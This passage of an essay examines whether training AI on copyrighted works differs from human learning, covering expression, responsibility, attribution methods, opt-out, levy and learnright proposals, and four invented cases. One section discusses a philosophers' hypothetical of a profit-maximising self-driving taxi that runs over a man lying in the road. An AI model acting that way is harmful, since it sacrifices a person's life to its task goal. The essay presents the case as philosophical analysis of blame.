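People don't lose the freedom to learn when they lose their memory. In 1953 an operation left Henry Molaison unable to form lasting memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he didn't remember having tried it before. If he had learned a skill from a drawing manual in the same way, nobody would say that forgetting the manual meant he needed its author's permission.

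Learning could still make Molaison's life better or worse, so he had an interest in it. On the ordinary view, a model has no such interest. That removes one reason for leaving the student free, since restricting a model's training would burden the company and its customers but not the model.

A model's lack of memory has no bearing on how much it harms authors. A novelist loses the same sale whether the rival book came from a model with fixed weights or from an agent with ten years of notes. A defender of training could even argue that a learner without a memory intrudes less, like a stranger on a bus who will have forgotten everyone by evening. A critic therefore has to explain why a learner's lack of memory or feeling should give authors a claim. Brauneis and Bozenhard each offer an explanation.

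### Three senses of expression

Brauneis begins with a different defence of training, made by Matthew Sag and several other scholars, who argue that training is lawful because it makes a "non-expressive use" of works. Brauneis thinks this phrase is persuasive in large part because one of its words has three meanings.

| Sense of "expression" | What it refers to | People who learn from a work | Training |
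|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutive | The author's individual creative choices | Use it | Uses it |
| Actionable | Enough of those choices that copying them into a new work infringes | Rarely copy it | Rarely copies it |
| Felt | The pleasure or other response of someone who meets the work | Cannot avoid it | Does not involve it |

The narrator of George Saunders's story *Fox 8* is a fox who writes "Chikens" for "chickens". The misspelling is constitutive expression because it is one of Saunders's creative choices, but another writer could borrow it without infringing copyright. Actionable expression, which others cannot copy without infringing, requires more than a single misspelling. In 1930 Judge Learned Hand compared the film *The Cohens and the Kellys* with the play *Abie's Irish Rose*. Both were about a secret romance in New York between a Jewish and an Irish Catholic lover, whose fathers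 quarrel and make up. Hand ruled that the film had not taken enough from the play to infringe.

Training uses constitutive expression, just as the student does when she studies how a novelist holds back a secret. Developers often say that training ignores an author's creative choices. OpenAI told the Copyright Office that an image model learns from pictures of cups what makes something a cup, a fact that nobody owns. But when Brauneis searched LAION-5B, the collection behind Stable Diffusion, for the word "cup", he found an impressionist oil painting, a whimsical dragon and a surrealist sketch of a castle that contains no cup, only a moat shaped like a teacup. The captions name styles and living artists. A developer who only wanted to teach a model about cups would have left such pictures out, but one who wants to sell pictures in many styles needs them.

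Actionable expression doesn't separate the student from the computer either, provided that developers can prevent memorised output, since most human authors also write books that infringe nothing. That leaves only felt expression. A student may laugh at a novel, get bored or lose sleep over it, but as far as anyone knows, a computer that processes the same novel does none of these things.

Brauneis accepts this difference but denies that it helps developers. He argues that copyright has always protected works for what they teach as well as for the pleasure they give. The first American copyright statute, in 1790, was for the encouragement of learning, and practical books dominated the early registrations. People mostly buy a treatise on bookkeeping to learn its method. Anyone may use that method, but that has never made it lawful to copy the treatise in order to learn it. Novels and paintings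 teach too, since painters learn perspective from other people's pictures as well as from manuals. So a developer that trains on them is not using them for a new purpose.

Brauneis also imagines an employer who gives workers a drug that stops them enjoying anything, then has them read novels and write to order. If use without feeling were fair use, this employer could copy every novel for free, while one who let workers enjoy their reading would have to pay. He adds that the scheme would probably fail, because people almost certainly learn worse without their feelings.

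The example is good evidence that a lack of feeling doesn't excuse copying, but not that it makes copying worse, so it doesn't change the case of the company that bought its 200 novels. Brauneis also accepts that a use nobody enjoys may deserve a lower price. Stability AI, for example, trained a music generator on recordings it had licensed through the platform Audiosparx. About a tenth of the musicians opted out at first, and the others receive a payment that Brauneis thinks is almost certainly far smaller than the fee for putting their music in a film.

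### Readers who can come back

Brauneis counts a model's lack of feeling against developers who claim that training is just reading. OpenAI stresses that it trains on publicly available material, so Brauneis asks why people make their work public. A singer hopes that listeners will like one song and pay for a concert. A columnist wants to change minds, a photographer earns money from the advertisements beside her pictures, and many people just want others to like them. These aims all require an audience that can feel something, remember it and act on it.

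Courts have sometimes let people view works without meeting the author's terms. In 2014 a federal appeals court allowed customers of the broadcaster Dish Network to skip the advertisements that paid for the programmes they had recorded. The same court had earlier held that a website does not itself display a photograph when it shows a copy stored on someone else's server, so a photographer can find her pictures on a stranger's page beside the stranger's advertisements. Brauneis replies that people in these cases still see the work and can remember who made it, so its maker still gains a reputation.

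Brauneis's reply depends on what the audience may do later, which need not involve the learner's feelings. A search engine's crawler feels nothing, and most authors welcome it because it sends them readers. A student who borrows a novel, forgets the author's name and never buys another book brings the author nothing, yet she needs no permission. Brauneis could say that authors publish for the public as a whole and accept that some readers will be like her. But then a chatbot that names novelists and sends people to their books would answer part of his complaint without feeling anything. The company's customers, who order a thriller and never hear of the 200 novelists, give those novelists no such benefit.

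### Praise, blame and reasons

Bozenhard looks for the difference between human learning and AI training in what other people may demand of a learner. He uses the term "inspirational responsibility" for the responsibility creators bear for how they use and engage with other people's work. It is partly aesthetic. Readers praise James Joyce for what he made of Homer's *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*, and may fault a fan fiction writer who adds nothing interesting to the original. It is also partly moral, covering credit, recognition and respect for other creators' interests. Either kind of responsibility can mean that a person deserves praise or blame, or that others may ask for her reasons.

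Bozenhard extends this to learning that produces nothing. Someone who reads a book of misogynistic jokes may have to explain why. Nobody asks a model why it extracted patterns from the same book. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can be responsible for how they learn from and use others' work, because they are persons.
2. AI models are not persons and cannot bear this responsibility.
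3. Creative life depends on it, because without it people would care less about credit, originality and trust between colleagues.
4. So there is a reason to restrict AI training that does not apply to human learning.

This meets McIntyre's demand for a difference that is both clear and morally relevant. But a three-year-old who learns songs from a record can't answer for what she does with them, and she is as free to listen as her parents are. Bozenhard could say that she is a person and will grow into the responsibility. Some people with severe dementia will never regain it, and they may listen too. It seems that their freedom comes from being persons, and that responsibility is something most persons also have.

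The obvious objection is that the people behind a model can answer for it. Bozenhard replies that responsibility may then be spread so widely that there is too much of it. He takes the idea from Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, but Kiener's own argument gives him little support. Kiener discusses a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver still owes the parents an explanation, because he caused the kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against.

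Kiener then replaces the driver with software. Engineers, testers, regulators and users may all have contributed to the crash, and each of them owes an explanation. Neither the number of people involved nor having contributed only a little excuses anyone, though the size of a contribution may affect how strong the duty is. Dealing with so many answerable people is difficult in practice, but there are still people to ask for an explanation.

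The company with the 200 novels can therefore explain why it chose those books, why it didn't write to the novelists, and whether it tested the weights for memorised passages. A customer can explain why she asked for a thriller in a particular writer's manner. Neither can explain why the model's novel hides a letter until chapter nine. The student could often explain such a choice, though George Harrison couldn't explain where his tune came from. The difference is real, but it concerns particular borrowings and is a matter of degree. Kiener's test also requires a duty to guard against the harm. A developer plausibly has such a duty for memorised text, but the two sides disagree about whether it has one for technique.

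### A taxi that only wants profit

Some philosophers reject Bozenhard's second step. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, describe a taxi driver who cares only about profit. In a dark, narrow lane he finds a man lying in the road. Stopping would take time and nobody is watching, so he drives over the man. They also describe a self-driving taxi that has learned to maximise profit and does the same for the same reason. They argue that if the driver's indifference makes him blameworthy, the taxi's indifference makes it blameworthy too.

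Their argument requires the taxi to have desires, but not feelings. On one theory they discuss, to desire something is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward, and many AI systems have such a system. An agent is then blameworthy for an act if it acts that way because it has no desire for what is right. This limited kind of blame means judging the agent ruthless and disapproving of what it did. It doesn't imply that the taxi deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation.

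By this standard, a model that a company had rewarded only for sales might be blameworthy for copying a plot. Altehenger and Menges (2024) add that blaming AI systems can serve many of the same purposes as blaming people, such as protesting or showing which rules the critic stands by. The philosopher Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, warns that treating AI as a moral agent makes it easier for its makers to dodge responsibility. The two views are compatible in theory because Altehenger and colleagues leave room for blaming the designers as well, but in practice a company would much prefer readers to blame its software.

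Even if Altehenger and colleagues are right, Bozenhard keeps part of his argument, because their taxi still can't give reasons for what it does. But if a later system could, Bozenhard's reason for restricting its training would disappear. A company could then gain the freedom to train by building a machine that can be held responsible, even though the novelists would have no less to complain about than before.

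Bozenhard leaves open what property right would follow from his idea. If the problem is that nobody can answer for what a model borrows, the most direct remedy is to require developers to keep records and give reasons. Giving authors a right to refuse goes further, and Bozenhard would need to explain why the lack of an answerable learner entitles them to it.

### Finding the source

Giving credit requires knowing where something came from, and several groups are trying to trace a model's output back to its training data. This can mean either finding the training texts that resemble the output or finding the ones that made the model produce it.

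The toy model illustrates the second question. After training on both sentences, it gave "people" a probability of 36 per cent. Training on Snicket's sentence alone would have given 27 per cent, so Austen's sentence accounts for nine points. As with unlearning, retraining without Austen gives the exact answer, but nobody can afford to retrain a large model for every book. The classic shortcut estimates the effect with a table that has one entry for every pair of weights, or nearly five sextillion entries (a 5 followed by 21 zeros) for a model with 70 billion weights.

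*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the calculation as intractable and looks for similar passages in the training data instead. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a similar tool for the OLMo models, whose training text is public. But that tool searches for documents close to the user's prompt, so it would return the same documents whatever the model answered. In general, similarity is a poor guide to influence. A search might find a Hemingway pastiche that contributed almost nothing and miss a sea story that taught the model how to pace a courtroom scene.

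Other methods try to trace an output to its causes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) creates two versions of a model, one more likely to produce a given output and one less likely. The training passages whose prediction error differs between the two versions are the likely sources. The method works for style as well as facts, and its results agreed closely with those from models retrained from scratch. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) builds tracing into the model, so that each token is linked to the learned components that made it more likely. The paper connects this to credit and royalties for authors, but leaves tracing an output to whole documents for future work.

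Such results need careful checking. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour with a known cause in a small model and tested whether tracing methods could find that cause. A control method ignored the behaviour and ranked training steps by the size of the adjustment they called for. It did more than four times better than chance, and in two of three runs it matched or beat the best real method. The study used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own output, so the findings may not carry over to training on books. If they do, a royalty system built on scores like these could pay authors for the wrong reason.

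People don't trace their influences this precisely either. The student's acknowledgements list the novelists she remembers and believes she learned from, and nobody checks the list by retraining her without one of them. A scholar cites the works she consulted, however much each one shaped her conclusions. The company could likewise publish the titles of its 200 novels without tracing their influence. If a developer trained on millions of works, the list would be too long to mean much to a reader, but any author could still search it for her name.

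### If a model mattered for its own sake

The comparison so far depends on the assumption that training doesn't benefit the model. McIntyre's argument from freedom of thought depends on the same assumption, since it relies on models having no moral status. Altehenger and colleagues point out that nobody has settled which physical or functional properties feelings depend on, so we can't rule out that an AI system could have feelings.

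Moral status alone wouldn't give an AI system the freedom to learn from novels. Most people think hens matter for their own sake, but no one concludes that hens have a right to read. The reasons students have that freedom would apply to a system only if it had an interest in learning or in thinking for itself.

If an AI system could remember, feel and answer for what it does, the freedom to learn would belong to the system, and the company training it could not simply rely on that freedom to copy works. A publisher that employs a student can't photocopy novels for her on the ground that she is free to read them, and parents can't copy picture books because their child is free to look at them. The parents are probably the closer comparison, since a developer chooses the works before there is a learner who could want anything.

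If the model had the standing of a human student, the company would be worse off in other ways, because nobody may own, rent out or delete a student. An order to remove a book from the model's weights now looks like a correction to a file, but it would start to resemble an order to make a person forget. If each copy of the model counted as a separate reader, the company would also find it harder to justify buying only one set of books.

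If an AI's own interests counted, the novelists would face the same competition as before, but they might have to think about it differently. Mill's point that success in a crowded profession always disappoints somebody would then cover competition from AIs too. The novelists' complaint would be mainly about how many AIs they had to compete with, and about the company that profited from the AIs' work.

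## Choosing a rule and applying it to cases

As long as models have no interests of their own, a rule about training governs the companies that train them and the authors whose works those companies use. People have proposed several such rules, and each suits a different view of how a company training a model differs from a student.

| Rule | What a developer must do | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
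| Same freedom as people | What a reader must do, and no more | No difference between training and reading matters |
| Liability for outputs only | Pay when its model's output copies a work | Only copying that reaches the public harms authors |
| Lawful copies only | Buy, borrow or license each work | People need lawful copies too |
| Opt-out | Leave out works whose owners object | Authors published for people and did not expect training |
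| Levy | Pay into a fund for authors | Models harm authors as a group, or the price of one copy is too low |
| Opt-in or learnright | Get permission first | Authors have a claim over machine learning that they lack over human learning |

Giving companies the same freedom as people would restrict them more than it might seem. The student has to get her novels lawfully, and she is liable if she copies from memory, as George Harrison was. Under the same rules, a company would have to get its books lawfully and would be liable for copying in its output. Perault comes close to this position, since he wants lawmakers to reaffirm fair use but also to prohibit unlawful access.

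Other defenders of AI training ask for more freedom than a student has. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Promote the Progress Legalize Learning* (2025) proposes to "regulate outputs, not inputs". If lawmakers adopted only that rule, a company could train on a pirate library and owe nothing until its model copied someone's work.

Liability for outputs covers memorised passages that reach users. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* defends training but accepts that such passages may infringe. However, it rejects the market dilution theory as unconstitutional, and an outputs-only rule does not help an author whose main worry is dilution.

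### Opting out and refusing in print

European Union law already lets copyright owners opt out of its exception for text and data mining. Article 4 of a 2019 copyright directive limits the exception to "lawfully accessible" works that their owners have not reserved. Nobody yet knows whether the EU's highest court will apply the exception to generative AI. Szpunar (2026), whose *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* advises the court but does not bind it, takes the provisional view that the exception can cover training. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) explains that he also urges the judges to leave the question for another case, because there is no evidence that Google trained its models on the articles of the Hungarian publisher that sued it.

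An opt-out rule lets developers train on a work unless its owner objects, while an opt-in rule requires them to ask first. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta funded, Biga (2026) prefers the opt-out because developers need not negotiate a licence for every item and owners can still refuse. He admits that easier access to data means smaller direct benefits for its owners. He also says that an opt-out works only if owners can express it in a standard form that software can read. According to Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), no such standard exists, and developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists pages that crawlers should leave alone. Even if an illustrator opts out on her own site, copies of her pictures may also appear on many other sites without the opt-out.

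The ability to refuse is of little use to someone who would lose too much by refusing. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, asks whether the weaker side can effectively refuse. He points out that Szpunar assumes publishers can bargain with a company like Google, though no competition authority has found that they can.

Some copyright owners now state in print that they refuse AI training. In October 2024 the publisher Penguin Random House issued a copyright notice that forbids using its books to train AI and opts them out of the European exception for text and data mining. The head of the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, welcomed such notices because they make clear what needs the owner's consent. The blogger giovanh, who reports both statements in *Why training AI can't be IP theft* (2025), objects that publishers are claiming a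 right that copyright doesn't include. According to Tech Policy Press, nearly 10,000 writers put their names to *Don't Steal This Book* in 2026, which contains only those names.

These refusals are good evidence of what the owners want. A developer can't claim that Penguin Random House silently agreed to training, and Goetze's argument from artists' expectations is stronger when the artists have written their expectations down. But an owner can't create a right just by claiming it in a notice. A printed ban on learning would not bind the student, and a notice about machines likewise needs some further reason to bind a company. The directive supplies a legal reason in the EU, but in the United States an owner can't cancel fair use with a notice.

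The notices are also weak evidence of what owners who haven't printed one want. Most books on sale are older than the dispute, so the lack of a notice in them isn't consent. A publisher's notice may not express the author's wishes, since she might be happy to see her book in a training set. The publisher might also refuse in print and sell a licence the next year.

### The learnright proposal

Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, propose to give owners an exclusive right to license their works for AI training. American copyright already contains six exclusive rights, and the learnright would be a seventh. It would not apply to human learning. RightsTech's *Could a 'Learnright' Be the Solution to the AI vs. Copyright Question?* describes how the system would work, and Malone and Pasquale add some details in Tech Policy Press:

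1. An owner who wants protection registers her work, so that developers know whom to ask.
2. A developer needs a licence to train on a registered work.
3. Brokers represent many owners at once and sell licences that cover all their works, as the American society ASCAP does for songwriters.
4. Supply and demand set the price, and large developers pay more than small ones.
5. Developers document their training data for auditors, and employees who report unlicensed use earn a reward.

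The proposers call this an opt-in system because owners opt into protection, but for developers it works much like Europe's opt-out, since they can use a work until its owner acts. The main practical difference is the register, which saves developers from searching the web for notices. Creative Commons wants a European register of opt-outs, which would make the two systems even more alike.

Pasquale and colleagues justify the right by the speed and low cost of machine learning. Eastwood, in *How ‘learnrights’ would compensate creators for AI model training*, lists three further arguments from their article. First, people will create less if they aren't paid, and future models will then have less to learn from. Second, AI companies complained when the Chinese developer DeepSeek allegedly used their intellectual property, so they should not use other people's intellectual property for free.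 Third, acknowledging influences is part of honest creative work.

The argument about incentives is the best of these, but it depends on a forecast and supports any scheme that pays authors. The complaint about DeepSeek exposes an inconsistency that companies could remove by letting rivals learn from their models. The argument about acknowledgement supports giving credit but not paying a fee, because scholars cite the books they use without paying for the ideas in them.

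The right would also apply in cases that its justification doesn't cover. The hobbyist with ten books on her shelf would need ten licences if the rights holders had registered them. RightsTech finds other gaps. The article contains no draft law and doesn't explain how to define machine learning without including activities that are now legal. It doesn't say whether further training of an existing model needs a new licence, or what happens to a model when a licence expires. A broker that represented every major publisher could charge what it liked, while a few very large buyers could force prices down.

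### Craig's copyright trap

In *The AI-Copyright Trap*, the Canadian law professor Craig (2025) shares many of the critics' worries about generative AI but thinks copyright is the wrong remedy. She calls the belief that copyright best protects human creators a trap, because it attracts struggling artists but mainly benefits large companies.

One mistake is to assume that anything valuable must belong to somebody. Craig quotes the legal scholar Wendy Gordon, who wrote that no culture could exist if it prohibited all free riding. Her point counts against an argument that Malone and Pasquale make in Tech Policy Press. They write that AI companies profit from works while creators receive nothing, and that this "alone" makes a compelling case for payment. A student who learns from second-hand novels also profits while the novelists receive nothing from her purchases, so if AI companies should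 pay and she should not, the reason must be some other difference between them.

Another approach is to treat copying as wrong in itself. Craig, like Bracha, thinks that copies no person will ever read should not matter. A defender of the learnright can agree with her, because the learnright would be a new right and doesn't depend on training already being an infringement.

Finally, Craig disputes the belief that stronger copyright supports artists. Publishers and record labels often own the rights, and she says lawmakers have expanded copyright for decades while creators got poorer. She cites the writer Cory Doctorow's view that trade unions have done more for creators' incomes. She also expects payments for training to be tiny, like the novelist's $4 share of a billion dollars.

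Registration weakens this last point. If owners registered only one word in a hundred and the developers still paid a billion dollars, the novelist would get about $430. But developers would probably pay less for less material, and her publisher might keep part of her payment.

Craig also warns about the effect on models that don't generate content. Copyright covers a doctor's photograph of a wound as well as a comic strip, so a right designed to protect novelists could obstruct software that estimates whether a tumour is benign. She would rather use taxes, competition law, labour law, arts funding or a basic income. In AI lab TL;DR's *The Copyright Trap and AI Policy*, she suggests taxing large technology companies to pay for culture. These measures could help illustrators whether or not a developer had used their pictures, but they would not let illustrators refuse that use.

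### Whether the right would spread

Some opponents of a right over machine learning fear that it would eventually restrict people. According to giovanh, a model is a tool, not a learner, so the law would have to separate people who learn with a tool from people who learn without one. He sees no principled place to draw that line and thinks any limit on what training does would also limit human learning.

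Lawmakers and owners do restrict tools without restricting the people who use them, as McIntyre's gallery does with cameras. RightsTech gives the example of American law, which since 1995 has granted owners of sound recordings a right over digital transmissions but not over ordinary radio. RightsTech adds that this distinction reflected the political influence of broadcasters more than any principle. Political influence could shape a rule for AI training in the same way.

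The fear is more reasonable where people and software work together. For example, a linguist counts words by computer, a blind reader uses a program that describes pictures, and a novelist might train a small model on the books she owns to test her plots. A law could exempt these uses, but someone would have to write the exemptions, and the learnright has no wording yet.

The other fear is that the right would favour large firms. Craig quotes Shawn Presser, who compiled Books3, as saying that without collections like his only "billion-dollar corporations" could build large language models. Firms of that size can afford licences and lawyers. But they also do well without the right, because they own the computers and, in Meta's case, years of users' posts. A rule could favour them more or less than free training does, depending on details such as whether fees rise with revenue.

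### Paying without asking

A levy avoids individual negotiations. Pasquale and Sun (2024) would require AI companies to remove the works of owners who object and can document infringement, and to pay a levy to other owners whose works they use without a licence. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes that companies selling access in the EU to models trained on publicly available content pay a share of that revenue into one fund. In return, owners could no longer opt such content out of training, though they could still put their works behind a paywall and license them. Most of the money would go to creators and rights holders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. The rest would go to libraries, archives and other keepers of public collections. Open Future consulted AI developers, including the French company Mistral, which had itself called for a levy.

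A levy suits a harm that authors suffer as a group. The novelist lost 600 sales because the company trained on the 200 novels, but only three of those losses came from its training on her own book, so a licence for that book alone would leave nearly all of her loss uncompensated. A fund financed by the levy could pay her without tracing her individual loss. But it would also pay authors who would rather refuse to let their work be used, and an illustrator who objects to AI on principle may not think money settles the objection.

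Belgian law also offers a partial answer to Craig's point that publishers own the rights. It gives authors and performers a right to payment from streaming and content-sharing services, which they keep even after assigning their other rights. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar accepts this separation in principle but objects to some of the detailed rules, and he insists that authors must remain free to allow uses without charge. The Belgian law isn't about training, but lawmakers could copy its design. They may soon have the chance, since eleven EU governments want new rules for AI, according to Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026).

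### Four cases

Developers rarely publish the numbers that would be needed to compare real systems, so the figures below are invented.

| | General model, rented out | Same model, open weights | Model of one illustrator | Skin-cancer classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works used | 2 million bought books | 2 million bought books | 3,000 pictures | 500,000 photographs from medical journals |
| Memorised | 0.1%, or 2,000 books | 0.1%, or 2,000 books | 2.5%, or 75 pictures | None |
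| Output | 10 billion answers a year, by subscription | A million free downloads | 40,000 pictures a year at $2 | 2 million results a year at $1 |

The company that rents out a general model paid $10 for each book, or $20 million in total, so it has lawful copies. The books contain about 200 billion words, or 600 lifetimes of reading, but reading a lot does no harm in itself. The model's weights also contain 2,000 memorised books. If the model repeated text as often as ChatGPT did in OpenAI's sample, about once in 830,000 conversations, its users would receive some 12,000 copied passages a year. The company should be responsible for those passages, and it can reduce their number because it controls the filter and can replace the model. The Munich judges would also object to the memorised books in the weights.

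The remaining issue, competition, decides the case. If one answer in 10,000 is a story that a customer would otherwise have bought from a person, human writers lose a million sales a year, even though most of the stories copy nobody. Defenders and critics will disagree, as Alsup and Chhabria did, about whether such competition counts. Critics can add that a novelist who earned perhaps $1 in royalties from the company's single copy deserves more.

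A levy is the natural compromise. If the company earned $5 billion a year and paid 1 per cent into a fund, the fund would receive $50 million a year, or $25 for each book. That is more than a single royalty but too little to live on, which fits Craig's prediction. Bought books might also fall outside Open Future's scheme, which concerns publicly available content.

Now suppose the company releases **the same model with open weights**, and a million people have a copy. Each copy contains the 2,000 memorised books, which amounts to two billion copies of books, even if hardly anyone ever extracts one. The company can't recall these copies or filter what they produce, so memorisation, which was a manageable fault in the rented model, is here a reason not to publish the weights.

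The company can fix this before release. If removing duplicates cut memorisation tenfold, as it did for Katherine Lee's team, 200 memorised books would remain, and the company could drop those and train again. Once tests found no long copied passages, the argument from the circulation of ideas would support this model more than the rented one.

Critics would still object that the novelists face as much competition as before, with no subscription income for a levy to draw on. Open Future would exempt the release and charge any firm that later sold access to the model, so a reader who generated thrillers at home would pay nothing. A novelist who opted out a month after the release would be too late to affect the released model.

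**A model trained on one illustrator.** A company further trains a general image model on 3,000 pictures from one illustrator's public website. It sells pictures in her style for $2 each, earning $80,000 a year. Her commissions, at $500 each, fall from 60 a year to 40, so she loses $10,000 a year.

She put the pictures online publicly, so the company had lawful access unless she had reserved them under European law. The share of memorised pictures is the one giovanh quotes from an experiment in which researchers recovered 1,280 training images from a model they had trained themselves. The company could delete the 75 pictures and keep selling. The total number of works is also small, since an art student may see 3,000 pictures in a term.

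The deciding difference is that the output uses one identifiable person's work to compete with her. With the general model, no single author could show much of a loss from the use of her book, but this illustrator can. The usual objections to asking permission also do not apply, because the company needs to write only one letter, and a licence fee of a fifth of its sales would bring her $16,000, more than she lost.

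Defenders such as Craig reply that copyright leaves style free for good reason, and a human imitator could lawfully take the same 20 commissions. Suppose the company had paid ten artists to draw 300 pictures each in the illustrator's manner and trained on those instead of hers. She might still have lost the $10,000. A critic who thinks she would still have a complaint is objecting to imitation by machine, whatever the training data. Otherwise, the critic must explain why using her own pictures makes the difference. Part of the answer may be that the company saved the $300,000 it would have paid the artists at $100 a picture.

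**The skin-cancer classifier.** The last company subscribes to medical journals and trains a model on 500,000 photographs from them. A clinic sends in a picture of a mole and gets back a probability that it is malignant. The model can't output a photograph or a paragraph, and nobody will cancel a journal subscription because of it. The white paper by the MIT working group describes a similar real system, a neural network that extracts from scholarly articles the conditions for making metal oxides.

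This case goes in the company's favour because the classifier does not produce a substitute for the photographs. Many of the photographers are dermatologists, and the classifier may take some of their diagnostic work, but copyright has never protected a doctor's practice. Patients in the photographs may object on privacy grounds, and clinics have good reason to ask whether the training data included dark skin as well as pale. Those concerns are reasons to get patients' consent and to tell clinics what the data included, but they don't justify paying the photographers.

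Supporters of the learnright could still disagree, because their right covers AI training in general, and a journal publisher that registered its photographs could charge for their use in training or refuse to allow it. The company's position would also be worse if the publisher sold a labelled collection for training classifiers and the company had copied it without paying, which would resemble Ross Intelligence's use of Westlaw's headnotes.

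### One difference at a time

People on both sides often pick the difference that suits them and apply it to every case. A critic who has seen Llama recite *Harry Potter* may conclude that all training is copying, although nobody can get a photograph out of the classifier. A defender may point to the classifier and conclude that all training is harmless analysis, although that doesn't fit the illustrator's case. The number of works used can also mislead, since the classifier used more than 160 times as many as the illustrator's model, yet its owner has much less to justify.

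Critics also tend to conclude that because a model isn't human, a company may not train it. But hardly anyone wants to stop a company from training the classifier, which can't hold a conversation or give a reason for anything and so is less like a student than any chatbot is. Critics need another premise, such as that the difference between people and machines removes a limit that protected authors, or that only persons have the interest that the freedom to learn serves.

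Even then it may show only that the company can't use the student's justification. The photographs' owners might still have no grounds for complaint, because training can be permissible for reasons unrelated to how people learn. The case for letting search engines index the web, for example, doesn't depend on their resembling human readers.
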